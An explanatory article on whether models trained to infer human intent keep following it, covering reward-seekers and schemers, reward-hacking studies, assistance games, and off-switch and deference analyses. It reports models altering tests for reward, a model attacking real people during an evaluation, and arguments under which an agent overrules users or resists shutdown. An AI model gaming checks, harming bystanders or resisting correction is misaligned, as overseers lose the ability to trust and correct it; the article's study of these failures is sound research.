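# Whether a Model Trained to Infer Human Intent Keeps Following It Outside Training

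## The question, and four kinds of model that look alike in training

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. Much of the training that turns a language model into an assistant consists of scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like those that scored well. A model can do well in this training by working out what the people responsible for it want, because their wishes usually predict the scores. Good results in training do not show whether the model would still act on those wishes if no score were at stake, if the score were mistaken, or if it could tamper with the scoring.

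Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and adds that for a list of even length the function should return the average of the two middle values. The assistant writes the code. Then a set of tests that the assistant cannot see runs the function on a few dozen lists and counts the correct answers.

The user's *intent* here is a working median function. In general, intent is what the user or developer wants the model to do, which may differ from what earns a score. An *overseer* is a person or organisation whose wishes the model should serve. The tests are the *grader*, which means whatever scores the model's output. A grader can be a test suite, an evaluation script, a monitor on a deployed system, or a reward model, which is a second neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Reward* is the number that the training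 software computes from the grader's score and uses to change the model.

Since the assistant cannot see the tests, its best guide to them is the request. Working out what the user means is therefore also a way to earn reward. (The theory of assistance games studies a purer case, in which human and machine share a payoff that only the human knows.)

### How scores change the model

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The assistant writes many versions of the function, with some randomness in each, and the tests score them. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps behind high-scoring versions more likely and the steps behind low-scoring versions less likely. This repeats over many tasks. The algorithm never checks why the model wrote a given version. If two different computations inside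 the model could have produced the same good function, the algorithm strengthens whichever one actually produced it.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, build a general account on this fact. Their example is also a coding agent, whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Training strengthens computations that led to rewarded actions, so they expect a trained model to contain computations that were strengthened because of how they affected behaviour. Some of these are little more than reflexes, and they call others motivations. A motivation for X favours the actions that the model expects to lead to X. They use the term to predict what a model does, and don't claim that the network has a part resembling a motive or a belief. Words such as "wants" and "aims" are safest in that sense when applied to a language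 model.

Training can only strengthen computations that occur during training. A model is *off-distribution* when its situation differs from those it trained on, and its behaviour there depends on which computations training happened to strengthen. The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Running right was a *proxy*, something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not outside it.

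That agent was fairly easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, because running right no longer earned the reward in those levels. But this fix requires situations in which the proxy and the goal earn different rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that it may fail when the proxy is the grader's own judgment. A model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in the new situations too, so training won't penalise it.

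### Four assistants that pass every test

Imagine four coding assistants that all return a correct median function.

One of the assistants wrote it because the user wanted it. This is *intent-following*, choosing actions because the overseer wants them. Serving the user is a *terminal aim* for this assistant, meaning an aim pursued for its own sake.

Another kind of model is a *reward-seeker*, which chooses actions because of a belief about what the grader rewards. It reads the request just as carefully, since the request helps it predict the tests, but serving the user is only an *instrumental aim*, one it has because it helps achieve another aim. Mallen and Shlegeris place reward-seekers in a wider family of *fitness-seekers*, whose terminal aim is to be favored by training's selection or to obtain a close cause of that, such as reward.

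A *schemer* performs well in training to get something it wants later. The stock example is a model that wants to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If it performed poorly, it might never gain the influence it needs to make them. Both the user's satisfaction and the score are means to that end.

The last assistant has no aim. It has *trained habits*, which are responses that training reinforced and that run in their usual context. It sorts the list, checks whether the length is even, and averages the middle pair. Real models may well mix habits with narrow motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes such "kludges" as tailored sets of proxies, such as hardcoding the expected test answers and flattering the user. How well a kludge performs depends on how varied training is. In an unfamiliar environment, a kludge may lack the right habit, while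 a model with a general motive such as reward-seeking can work out what would score well, and training will then strengthen that motive. Mallen and Shlegeris nevertheless find it quite plausible that developers use few enough kinds of reward for a kludge to suffice.

We cannot tell the assistants apart by their output as long as the tests reward what the user asked for. Højmark and colleagues stress this difficulty for reward-seekers in particular. The assistants do behave differently from one another in other situations.

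| Assistant | Tests match the request | One test is wrong | No grader runs | It can alter the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-follower | Passes | Follows the request and reports the faulty test | Works as before | Leaves them alone |
| Reward-seeker | Passes | Satisfies the wrong test | Uncertain; may act as if a grader were there | Alters them if it expects the higher score to count |
| Schemer | Passes | Satisfies the wrong test if that protects its later goal | Works well only while that serves the later goal | Weighs the score against the risk of exposure |
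| Trained habits | Passes | Does whatever training reinforced in similar cases | Mostly repeats its training behaviour | Alters them only if training reinforced that |

Suppose an error report shows that one test expects the answer 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but the user's rule gives 2.5. Code that honestly follows the request can't pass that test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates such conflicts by rewriting programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. Any pass therefore implies that the model violated the instructions. *EPISTEME* (2026), a study of how to expose cheating by coding agents, uses the same tasks and treats reporting the faulty test as the right response.

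Passing the wrong test counts against intent-following, but it does not show which of the other assistants produced the pass. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend, and a model can do this without thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues of their work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip, which could be pure habit. A reward-seeker, on the other hand, may never hack anything if honest work scores best.

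A model's behaviour when it can alter the tests is just as ambiguous. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that a model seeking the reward used in training would overwrite the reward value if it found a bug that let it, even if every test was failing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reports several models that modified tests or scoring code to get impossibly high scores. But the models received no reward from METR's scores. METR's explanation is that they learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks. That would fit a habit as well as a current interest in the score.

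### Knowing what the user wants and acting on it

The reward-seeker and the schemer may understand the user perfectly. Understanding is an ability, which a model shows by answering correctly when someone asks what the user meant. More training can improve that ability without changing the model's disposition to act on the answer.

Older cases of reward hacking gave no reason to distinguish knowing what people intend from acting on it. METR mentions an agent for the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant it to play. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, could sometimes tell that its hacks were not what the user intended. METR gave it the task of writing a fast program for a graphics processor, and o3 instead wrote code that retrieved the answer the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether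 this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its hacks were what the user intended.

On a different task, METR also tried prompts that told o3 to solve the problem the intended way, or told it not to cheat. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real-world consequences. METR allows that models may treat such tasks as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. A model that gives the right answer when someone asks afterwards also may not have considered that answer while it worked. But if o3 had only overlooked what the user wanted, the instructions should have helped, so oversight is a weak explanation.

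A more serious case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that attacking would harm real people. The model also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from that mistaken belief and how much from indifference to the harm it said it would cause.

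The opposite mix-up is also possible, where a model aims to follow intent but has a false belief about what people intend. Suppose training penalises an intent-following assistant for refusing to return 2 in the median example. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training might leave the assistant's aim unchanged but make it believe that developers want it to hard-code the answers that incorrect tests expect. Redwood Research describes an extreme form, in which an assistant believes it is following instructions as intended, but training has led it to think users want whatever earns reward. Most of the time, this assistant would be indistinguishable from a reward-seeker. However, convincing it that the user does not want the hack might change its behaviour, while the same information would not change the behaviour of a model that aims only for the score.

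### Three ways of losing intent-following

Even if an assistant starts out following intent, training may replace that aim with one that tracks reward more closely. Suppose one task in fifty has a wrong test of a kind the model can anticipate. An assistant that sticks to the request loses reward on every such task, and one that aims at the score does not, so each of these tasks makes aiming at the score slightly more influential. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that when the reward is flawed, training favours other motives over the ones the developer intended, but they don't claim that the intended motives must lose. Many models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them, and developers can make the intended motives prominent from the start.

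There is some evidence of a push in this direction. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight kinds of exploitable task. In the coding version, one test expected a wrong output, and the model had three attempts, seeing what the tests expected after each one. The researchers counted a solution as gaming if it passed every test, including the wrong one. They then compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. In each pair the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%, and the rise was much larger on coding tasks than on others. This does not show one aim displacing another, because some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough to cheat, and the researchers could not tell whether training had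 rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that led to them.

Intent-following can also stop without any change to the model. If the model served the user only as a means to another goal, it will stop when doing so no longer helps it reach that goal. Højmark and colleagues expect problems where oversight is absent, flawed or without leverage over the model. Without a grader, the approval a reward-seeker pursued is undefined, and a schemer has no reason to please graders that can no longer affect what it cares about.

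A reward-seeker in that position might still act as if it were being trained. Redwood Research distinguishes between models that always act on the possibility of being in training, however slim, and models that give reward less weight as they become more confident that they are not in training. The first kind would keep writing good median functions for a user who never tests them. Training gives some reason to expect this kind, because a model that does worse work whenever it wrongly believes itself unobserved will lose reward. But the pressure is weak if nothing in training makes the model as confident of being unobserved as real use would. If developers kept training the model while it was in use, a reward-seeker of either kind would still have reason to pursue reward.

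Finally, a model might revise its aims by reflecting on them. One commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay objected that their account omits reflection, and expected it to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful systems. Redwood Research gives two reasons why reflection might lead a model to drop aims like reward-seeking. A model that mostly aims for its current reward has little reason to preserve that aim in its future self, so any long-term goals it also has, however minor, may take over. And the concept of reward fits poorly in many situations a capable model might consider, such as having full control of the reward process.

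Redwood Research applies this argument to fitness-seekers and presents the outcome as hard to predict. The worry about ill-fitting concepts could also apply to intent. A user who asks for a median function has clear wishes about lists of even length, but probably has none about most of what a far more capable assistant could do. An assistant whose terminal aim is to do what the user wants would still have to decide what that aim means where the user has no view.

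## How an assistance game rewards inferring intent

Training a model by score does not determine what it aims at. In an assistance game, the machine is defined to have the same payoff as the human, and the theory works out what it should do while it is unsure what the human wants. This explains why such a machine would benefit from inferring intent, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces one.

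### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the theory its standard form. Earlier researchers had used inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's goals from their behaviour. But a machine shouldn't adopt those goals as its own. For example, a robot can usefully learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's fixed objective is to maximise the human's payoff, and it gets better at this as it learns what the payoff depends on.

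Formally, the game has these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, s
- a set of actions h for the human and a set of actions a for the assistant
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals, θ
- a payoff function R(s, h, a; θ), which gives a number for every combination of state, actions and goal
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know
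- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later payoffs count for less

Chance first picks a starting state and a goal, and only the human sees the goal. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same payoff. Their shared objective is the largest expected total, after discounting. (The literature calls R a reward, but "payoff" keeps it apart from the reward used in training.)

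The assistant has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it, because a better-informed assistant earns more for both of them. The game's definition doesn't require either to do so. In one example from the paper, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, and making two staples would earn 1.02, while making one of each would earn 1.00. But a robot that expects people to make whatever they like best would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore earns the most in total by making one of each, because the 0.02 lost at first is outweighed by the robot's better choice.

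The best pair of strategies requires the human and the assistant to have coordinated perfectly in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed plan. A common workaround is to fix a model of the human, π(h | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action h in state s with goal θ. This makes the human part of the environment, so only the assistant's strategy is left to compute. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden.

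The assistant handles θ by keeping a belief b, which assigns a probability to each goal. After each human action it multiplies the old probability of every goal by the probability of that action under that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(h | s, θ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about the human's goal (and, for the human, on the goal itself), so the assistant can forget the rest of the history without doing worse. Planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human, but experiments stayed small for years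 afterwards.

### When to act and when to ask

Suppose the user who wants a median function never gave the rule for lists of even length. The assistant considers two goals equally likely: returning the average of the two middle values, or returning the lower one. The user then specifies that the function should return a decimal number. Let's say that users who want the average do this with probability 0.9, and users who want the lower value with probability 0.2. The probability that this user wants the average rises to

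(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If a right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, guessing "average" has an expected reward of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Asking the user reduces the reward by 0.1 but guarantees the right answer, so its expected reward is 0.9, and the assistant should ask. If further evidence raised the probability that "average" is right to 0.97, the expected reward for guessing would be 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the assistant should guess without asking. Guessing is better than asking when this probability is above 0.95.

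The switching point depends on the stakes. If answering questions annoyed the user enough to cost 0.4, the assistant should already guess at 0.82. If a wrong guess cost 10, it should still ask at 0.97. The assistant needs no separate rule about being careful or polite, because the shared payoff already covers the user's time and the damage from mistakes. (The off-switch game, a later model, applies similar reasoning to an assistant that a person can turn off.)

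If getting information doesn't itself reduce the payoff, and the assistant's model of the user is right, the information can't lower the expected payoff, because the assistant can always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove this for any assistant that picks the best of a fixed set of actions. They also show that the information adds nothing if the assistant would do the same thing whatever it learned. In our example, either guess was worth 0 before the user specified anything. An assistant that watches whether the user asks for a decimal number, and guesses accordingly, is right 85% of the time, which is worth 0.70.

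A helper can't always wait for free information, because the user may already be at work. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks and must work out which two the person wants. Deciding late leaves little to help with, but a helper that commits early to the wrong blocks can lose a lot by having to change course.

### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks. They build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The goal θ is the finished house, which only the human can see. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block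 and lose 1 point for each mistake. The researchers tested the assistant on houses it had not encountered in training.

The researchers first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and paired it with a simulated human. Working alone, the simulated human placed or removed about 200 blocks and finished 71% of the house. With a PPO-trained assistant, it took 203 actions, and the assistant contributed nothing. The best tuned version contributed 7% of the house and reduced the human's actions to 191. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute these results to noise in the reward, since even a sensible guess about a hidden house is often wrong and the total reward also depends on what the human does. Early in training, the assistant mainly learns that placing blocks loses points, so it ends up doing almost nothing.

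The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game, both depend on things the assistant can't see, so the network has to predict them. The network takes the history of the game as input and produces four outputs: a probability for each action the assistant could take, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each kind of block at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action.

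The search then works as follows:

1. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out where the blocks would end up and estimates the payoff by averaging over the houses the human might want.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined. There it takes the network's estimate of the payoff still to come, and uses this to update its estimates for all the earlier steps.
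5. After many rounds of this, it favours the action it has chosen most often.

Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network. The adjustments move the action output towards the search's choices and the payoff estimate towards what the players actually earned. They also move the network's predictions of the house and the human's actions towards the true ones. The network can be trained to infer the human's goal this way because the simulator assigns the house, so the correct answer is known in every game. Developers rarely have the correct answer for what their users want.

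With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. The number of actions the human took fell from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant stopped contributing, as expected if it had been gathering evidence about the goal over time.

All of this depends on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two were reinforcement learning agents trained to build the houses as well as possible. They predicted real people's actions badly and worked much faster than people do, and assistants trained with them performed worst. Three models imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games. They predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated, and the best of them had finished only 41% of a house after ten minutes,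 compared with 80% for real people. The last three combined imitation with search. The one the researchers chose reached 75%, and the assistant trained with it also worked well with the other simulated humans.

The researchers then compared the resulting assistant with two built the way developers build language models. One learned to predict the human's next actions, much like a code-completion tool. The other was also trained to imitate an expert human helper. The simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with these two, and 179 with the assistant from the assistance game. The comparison omits reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage for language models, because the researchers found it hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

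After a practice round, 16 people each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero's assistant, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player broke one or two wrong ones.

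Moving from simulated to real people tests the assistant's model of the human. In simulation, the assistant works with a program much like the one it trained with, so it interprets that program's actions about as well as it ever will. Real players hesitate, make mistakes and have habits that the model doesn't capture. The assistant still helped them, so a model built from 18 games was good enough for this task. The study gives much less evidence about whether an assistant would keep serving people in unfamiliar circumstances, because the players wanted the same sort of house as in training and the assistant could never score well by building something they didn't want.

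### Goal inference built in or left to training

AssistanceZero's search uses its prediction of the human's goal to estimate each action's payoff, so a better prediction changes the estimate and can change the action it chooses. A network that learns from reward alone has no such built-in link. It may come to represent what people want, but training teaches it to use that knowledge only where doing so raised the reward.

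Networks trained with PPO may still be able to infer goals, despite PPO's failure in Minecraft. The Minecraft networks began with no knowledge of people, whereas language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning starts. As o3's hacks suggested, language models are more likely to have difficulty acting on what they understand of a person's intent than understanding it. A related worry in robotics is that some assistants correct a person's movements without inferring what the person is trying to do. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that the training data usually limits the help these systems can give, and that they may struggle with tasks and behaviour outside it.

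The built-in link is also weaker than it first appears. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the trained assistant did just as well when it skipped the search and took actions straight from the network's first output. The assistant then no longer calculates payoffs over possible goals when it acts. Goal inference shaped its training, but testing is needed to tell whether the finished network still relies on it, much as with a language model.

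Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge. For coding, they suggest representing the goal as a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. In the median example, a test that wrongly expects 2 would be part of the goal, and the assistant would earn the full payoff by satisfying it. The payoff in an assistance game is by definition what the human wants, but an actual training run has to substitute some grader.

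### Assistance games in 2026

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues wrote a program, REVOIR, that applies the choice between asking and acting to language models without training them. It has a language model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates how the user would answer a question under each meaning and estimates how much that answer would improve its response. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus the burden on the user, is higher than the value of acting now. A more common approach picks the question that reduces uncertainty the most, which can waste the user's time on details that don't affect the result.

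On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR gave better answers than ordinary prompting. Two uncertainty-based methods did nearly as well, but with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook for people with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a version of the factual task where users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. REVOIR plans only one step ahead, and language models simulated all the users in these tests.

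In the same experiments, GPT-5.4-mini with standard prompting asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and the extra effort barely improved its answers. The researchers conclude that the model used the additional reasoning to try to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to check what the user meant. So a model can be capable of judging sensibly whether to ask a question and still not do so unless something makes it.

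Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a failure that asking would avoid, in a setting where people communicate only through their actions. A person and a robot have two blocks left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Someone building the second shape alone could begin with either block, so a robot that assumes the person acts as if building alone learns only a little from a side block. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 1/4, a side block raises it to just 0.4, and the robot still builds the second shape. Placing a block on top would be worse, because only the second shape has a block there. Whenever the initial probability is below 1/3, a person who wants the first shape can't get it from this robot.

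Both sides can solve this by considering how the other will interpret the action. A person who wants the second shape can begin with the top block, which is unambiguous and carries no penalty. Beginning with a side block then signals the first shape, so one action is enough to identify the shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in every game where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They tested it only on this example.

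Their result holds only if the person signals which shape they want. If people want the first shape a quarter of the time, and those who want the second start with either block at random, the robot that takes actions at face value always builds the second shape and is right 75% of the time. The robot that looks for signals mistakes half of the second group for the first and is right only 62.5% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do, regardless of how accurate its model of them is, and so gives them more control. That is a good reason to prefer it for people who will learn the convention, but a weaker one for first-time users.

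In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how well a human and an assistant can do if they have to learn their strategies by playing. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the payoff. The researchers compare the players' total payoff with that of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ such pairs, so trying them all is impractical. The researchers' algorithms guarantee a 1 − 1/e share (about 63%) of the best pair's payoff, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as the square root of T if the players agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee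 a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

The guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, one that rarely changes plan, and the preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. These conditions are demanding, but the assistant's part is very simple. For each human action, it tracks which response has earned high payoffs. It has no belief about θ and needs to know only its own possible actions and the payoffs it receives. An assistant can therefore perform well in an assistance game without explicitly inferring what the human wants, provided it receives the true payoff after every round.

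### Helping by widening a person's options

In a rival proposal, the assistant increases a person's *empowerment* instead of inferring their goal. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can influence what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state that follows, where mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A person in a locked room has little empowerment because the outcome is much the same whatever they do. An assistant that increases empowerment would unlock the door without having to infer where the person wants to go.

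Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to code completion in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. When the next stretch of a program is predictable, programmers gain hardly any influence over the result by writing it themselves, so the assistant should write it and then stop. To train such an assistant, they cut off existing programs at random points and used a language model to find the longest continuation that was still likely enough as a whole. The assistant learned to produce only that continuation. In the example of computing a median, it might write the line that sorts the list and stop where the user has to choose a rule for lists of even length.

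Eighteen programmers tried the empowering assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Of the 18, 78% said they would rather use the empowering assistant. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. But its suggestions were also about half as long, and neither assistant was built to infer goals, so the results don't show that widening people's options works better than working out what they want.

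One advantage of this approach is that an assistant that doesn't guess someone's goal can't pursue a wrong guess. However, Ellis and colleagues themselves describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's payoff. Someone who wants a working median function may prefer a finished one to being given a well-placed choice. The approach can also leave out other people's interests. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations of an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment while a bystander shared the space. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of those 106 layouts, and the change made no significant difference in the others.

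## When an assistance-game agent stops deferring

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. An agent in an assistance game also has a reason to allow shutdown, because a person who reaches for the off switch probably knows something about the payoff they share. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for an agent that is unsure what the person wants and a person who doesn't make mistakes. The result weakens quickly as either condition fails.

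### The off-switch game

Suppose a user's program contains dozens of slightly different median functions, and the assistant could replace them all with its own. If the user would like them to be consistent, the change is worth U = 10. If other parts of the program rely on the old versions, U = −20. The user knows which is true and the assistant does not. The assistant has three options:

- act, which means making the change without asking, for a payoff of U
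- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- defer, which means proposing the change and waiting while the user either allows it (payoff U) or switches the assistant off (payoff 0)

A user who never errs allows the change when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore pays whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0,

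E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Deferring is strictly better if the assistant gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to U = 10 and 0.4 to U = −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user blocks the change whenever it would do harm.

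Deferring helps the agent only if the user's choice depends on U. If the off switch were equally likely to be triggered whether the action was good or bad, the agent would do no better by waiting than by choosing directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent defers because it is uncertain about the user's preferences and expects the user to choose well according to them.

### Confidence against human error

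Now let the probability of U = 10 rise to 0.98. Acting is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4 and deferring to a perfect user is worth 9.8, so the advantage of deferring has shrunk from 6 to 0.4. A user who sometimes presses the wrong button can easily cancel that out. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any pattern of human error. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability ε in good and bad cases alike, deferring is worth

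0.98 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.02 × ε × 20 = 9.8 − 10.2ε

This drops below 9.4 once ε exceeds about 3.9%. The same calculation at other levels of confidence gives:

| Probability that U = 10 | Acting | Deferring to a perfect user | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 42.9% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18.2% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

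In this example, deferring stops being worthwhile at the same user error rate at which a refusal stops changing the assistant's decision. Suppose a proposed change has a 0.98 probability of being good and the user errs 5% of the time. The probability that the user mistakenly refuses a good change is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, and the probability that the user correctly refuses a bad one is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, so about 72% of refusals are mistakes. Going ahead after a refusal still has an average payoff of about 1.6, so an assistant that maximises the user's payoff would overrule the user.

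An assistance-game agent should sometimes stop deferring. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that is certain of U, the human's utility, has no reason to defer to anyone who might err at all. Designers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because then it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adding more uncertainty than the evidence warranted strengthened the agent's incentive to defer but made it less useful. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

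Even when the stakes are modest, a small rate of misleading answers can make it better for an agent to act without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The booking's value to the traveller is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable traveller first is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the traveller's answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Answers can mislead because the assistant mishears them, or because people lie to others or themselves about what they want.

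Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Under the usual assumptions, the assistant always has a reason to listen, because free information can't hurt. Deferring can lower its payoff, though, because the assistant gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. The reason to listen also depends on those assumptions, since an agent can rationally turn down free information if it gives extra weight to worst cases or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

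### Fully updated deference

An assistant that keeps learning about its user tends to defer less over time. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated this with a robot that received an order at each step and could follow it or do something else. As the robot learned the human's preferences, it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When the robot's model was correct, this left the human better off than blind obedience. The same process is alarming if the robot has become confident of something false.

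Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies this to shutdown. Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely to be the right one and believes that people know which it is. It starts to pursue one, notices its programmers moving towards the off switch, and infers that the right goal is one of the other two. Suppose also that a compromise between those two would earn 50, people pursuing the right goal by themselves would earn 70, and the agent could earn 100 if it knew the right goal. If it had to choose between the compromise and shutting down, it would shut down. But it could earn close to 100 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal.

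An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain. Uncertainty that can never be resolved does not help either. Once the agent expects no further useful evidence, it weights each remaining goal by its probability and maximises the average, just as it would maximise a goal it was sure of.

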